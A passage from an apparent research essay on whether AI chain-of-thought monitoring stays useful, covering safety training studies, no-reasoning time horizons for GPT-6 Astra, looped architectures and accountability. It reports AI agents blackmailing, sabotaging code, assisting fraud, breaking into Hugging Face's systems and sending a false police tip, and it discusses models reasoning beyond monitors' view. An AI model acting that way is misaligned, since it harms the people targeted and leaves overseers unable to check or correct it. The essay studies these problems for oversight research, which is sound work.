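|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9%, 41.0% | 6.0%, 45.5% |
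| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6%, 39.2% | 21.2%, 49.8% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3%, 35.8% | 38.5%, 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5%, 71.7% | 44.9%, 14.8% |

The training changed behaviour a lot, but mostly by making the models either more or less willing to refuse in general. A model that had learned to apply the policies carefully should have improved in both columns, but none did.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that small models trained on the reasoning of larger ones learned to write the same kind of reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. For many requests that a model had answered unsafely, more than half of eight further attempts were safe. The internal states for unsafe responses were also closer to those of the original model, before the safety training. When the researchers sampled eight responses and kept the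 one least like the original model, successful attacks fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

If training makes a model both behave better and write about principles, the writing may cause the improvement or only accompany a deeper change. Ri and colleagues looked for signs that the writing is the cause by repeating their analysis of swings after several kinds of safety training. No kind of training consistently increased the number of swings that affected the outcome. Two methods that train the model on its own reasoning reduced that number, even though behaviour changed substantially.

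Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the clearest evidence that training on reasons can change conduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

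Those explanations were in the response to the user. The researchers had switched extended thinking off in the training data, so the model was not learning to write better private reasoning before acting. The model also improved after training on conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

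After the training on advice, the model's written reasoning in the blackmail scenario also changed. The model considered several options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. This reasoning may have helped the model behave well, but the experiments don't test that, because the researchers did not remove or replace the reasoning.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to make its safety decision before it writes any reasoning. Models trained this way refused most harmful requests, and they balanced this against needless refusals better than models trained with two rival methods. So a model can behave well on such requests without reasoning in writing first.

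Longer tasks may be different, since an agent has to keep track of what it has found and what it plans to do. Serious failures also continue in these tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents in experiments. To test whether reasoning from principles prevents such behaviour, researchers could resample the chain of thought of a model trained to reason this way until the principles no longer appear, then count how often the model still refuses to help with fraud.

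## Will the written reasoning stay necessary?

An AI agent that works on a task for hours has to keep its findings and plans somewhere. People who regard the chain of thought as working memory expect much of this to appear there, because they think a model can't do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. But which tasks are hard in this sense depends on how much the model can work out before it writes anything. Researchers can measure that by making the model answer without writing any reasoning first.

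### Measuring unwritten capability

The simplest measure is a model's accuracy when it has to answer at once. Accuracy is hard to compare across different kinds of question, though, so researchers often convert it into a time horizon. They estimate how long a person would need for each task, then find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If t is the time a person needs, they fit a curve of the form

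p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks of length t, corrected for lucky guesses. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) fits this curve to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. One version of the fit has h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.55. On that curve, the model solves about 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, half of those that take 18.7 minutes, and 34% of those that take an hour. So a horizon of 19 minutes doesn't mean that the model reliably solves 19-minute tasks.

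The minutes also measure how long a person takes, and people spend that time in different ways. Someone may need half an hour for a competition problem because they are slow at algebra, so solving it in one pass doesn't show that a model could do half an hour's worth of planning.

### Two estimates for GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's horizon without written reasoning on competition mathematics was 30.9 minutes in this test, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

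AISI warned that contamination (the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the training data) may have inflated Astra's figure. Contamination is a particular problem for this kind of test, because a model can reproduce a memorised answer without working through any steps. AISI also had little time for the evaluation.

The other estimate comes from researchers outside OpenAI, who ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so the researchers used the low-effort setting with a prompt that told the model to answer from recall. In one batch of 71,000 answers, they confirmed that the model had written no hidden reasoning. The table gives some of their results.

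| Tasks | Right without writing | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Crosswords | 24% | 28 seconds | 23 to 34 seconds |
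| KenKen (number grids) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7 to 25 seconds |

Astra's accuracy was almost the same on mathematics and chess, but the horizons differ by a factor of 20 because people solve the chess puzzles much faster.

Combining all the tasks into one horizon was difficult. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to fit a sensible curve. The first curve, fitted to the 31 sets with short answers, gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but it was so flat that success would fall from 80% on one-minute tasks to 20% on tasks of about 375 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Leaving out the sets where the score hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

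A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail all of those longer tasks. The commenter said only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. This seems right. The sixteen sets that allow a separate estimate have a median horizon of only about four minutes, but they exclude the sets on which Astra did best.

The same researchers also have some evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. When they put the numbers from 1 to 500 after the mathematics problems, Astra's score rose from 77.1% to about 89.5%. Extra positions at which to compute shouldn't help a model that remembers the answer, so Astra was probably calculating at least some of the answers. Astra can clearly do a lot of mathematics without writing out its reasoning, even if its horizon is uncertain by a factor of several.

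### Better prediction

The measure that developers use to track how well a model predicts text may also indicate how much it can do without writing. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity on that text is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

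On 10 November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also describes a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

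A likely reason is that human writing leaves out steps. A textbook may give the lengths of a right triangle's two legs and then state its perimeter. To predict that number well, a network has to do the missing arithmetic in a single pass. If so, developers can't easily avoid the effect, since the purpose of this stage of training is to improve prediction.

Wang, Low and colleagues found that the later stages (reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data) can give models more control over how their reasoning reads.

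They call both unwritten capability and this control imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but conclude that monitoring through the chain of thought will become harder as models improve. The proxies are imperfect partly because a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. In Dhoot's experiments, models mostly disclosed even the hints they could decode without writing out the steps. As unwritten capability grows, readers can no longer count on a model needing to write out the relevant reasoning, though it may often do so anyway.

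### Running the same layers again

The serial-computation argument assumes that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, removes this restriction by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. The last layer in the loop passes its output straight back to the first as an internal state of thousands of numbers, which holds far more information than one word and which nobody can read directly.

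A 32-layer network that runs all its layers twice can do as many steps in sequence as a 64-layer network. How much this helps depends on the task. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for the list of shuffles, going from 32 to 64 layers raises the limit from 64 shuffles to 16,384, provided repeated layers work as well as new ones. On a task without the pairing shortcut, such as repeated squaring, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps.

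The serial argument therefore still mostly holds for such tasks when a model runs through its layers twice, but it would barely hold after a hundred passes. The theorems about what transformers can't do without writing out intermediate steps assume a fixed number of layers, so they no longer apply if the number of loops can grow with the problem.

### Capability or architecture

In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* collects the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, who had measured the effect of filler tokens on earlier models, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He mainly feared that OpenAI would add more loops until the model did nearly all of its reasoning internally.

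Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which reassured several critics. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that twice the effective layers of GPT-4 didn't worry him much, but that a gradual move towards many loops would be very bad.

OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. AISI found the raw reasoning more compressed, with more unclear phrases, though a reader could generally follow it. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki said that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring the chain of thought.

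The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Pachocki likewise pointed to better initial training, which makes models more capable without written reasoning. He added that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure.

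*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general capability can't explain such a large change. It projects an unwritten horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from the trend in earlier models, whereas AISI measured about 31. But contamination may have inflated AISI's figure. The outside estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because its low end, 8 minutes, is within the range projected from capability alone.

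The two explanations also overlap. Looping may itself lower perplexity, and then a correlation between perplexity and unwritten capability would include part of the architecture's effect. draganover argues that architectural changes can raise unwritten capability further. The obvious test, which OpenAI could run but outsiders can't, is to train two models that differ only in whether they loop and compare them at equal perplexity.

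Developers can limit the loops if looping is responsible, but if the cause is better prediction, every developer will face the same problem with each stronger base model. This is why the post's author calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case.

The trend extends beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

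### Evidence in the other direction

Some kinds of training make the written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) followed two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A monitor read their reasoning to judge whether an added hint had influenced the answer. Its score was the share of influenced answers it correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified, so 80% on the first and 90% on the second would give 0.72.

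Over the first 300 training steps, the best scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. The next 500 steps added at most 0.09, and the score fell slightly with mathematics data. Training on instructions helped most, even when it came last. Scores for models first trained on other tasks rose from 0.542 to 0.639 and from 0.420 to 0.566 when they then trained on instructions.

The paper attributes the gains to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt. It did not find that answers depended more on the written steps. Fu and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect, since they found that similar training brought models closer to answering through their reasoning. Neither experiment used anything like a frontier model.

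OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, an earlier study of larger models, found that the models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did little to reduce monitorability. Astra's results are a reason not to assume these findings still hold.

The better reason to expect writing to remain necessary for a while is that Astra still needs it for many tasks. It fails most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles when it has to answer at once. OpenAI also has a set of mathematics problems that Astra solves only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, it can't do an arbitrarily long calculation in one pass.

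However, as with the biased loan assessment, a task can require a lot of written reasoning even when the part that matters to a reader requires none. The length of tasks that need written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what a model can leave out of it.

### Paying for readable reasoning

Developers can keep more of the reasoning in the text if they accept a trade-off. OpenAI's earlier study found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing for each answer. Developers could also limit the number of loops or add training that rewards informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that one such method, a mutual-information objective, improved three models whose reasoning had become less informative.

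A company that accepts these disadvantages has to compete with others that can offer a faster or stronger model. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the European Union's code of practice, the reporting requested in that paper becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has also said that it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't disclosed the limit, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps to it.

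The alternative is to rely on other methods, such as monitoring what a model does or reading its internal states. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a foundation for safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful method will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early, when nothing can replace it. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year, monitors based on internal states would be better than those based on the chain of thought. Greenblatt thought this could happen, but mainly because the chain of thought might lose nearly all its usefulness by then.

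Achiam's argument is a good reason to develop other methods now, but it doesn't show that developers should give up readable reasoning before those methods work. Monitoring actions is already effective against many kinds of harm, but an action such as approving a payment may look the same whether the model's reasons were good or bad.

### The argument from accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not make AI systems more capable at the expense of scrutability, which is people's ability to examine what a system did and why. Their article appeared on 18 November, after a series of incidents that summer. In one, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. They say that AI systems nobody can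 monitor undermine accountability for events like these.

The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument. Greenblatt, who took part in it, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and the work would have been much harder if the agents had reasoned internally. The investigators could use logs of the agents' actions to establish which systems the agents entered, but would have learned less from those logs about what the agents were trying to do.

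Written reasoning can still be wrong about an agent's motive, as the remarks about survival in the simulated blackmail case showed. It is more useful for reconstructing the agent's plan, including what the agent had found out and what it intended to do next, because later steps are more likely to depend on those lines.

Investigators also need access to the text. AISI intends to monitor models during cyber evaluations by reading the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.
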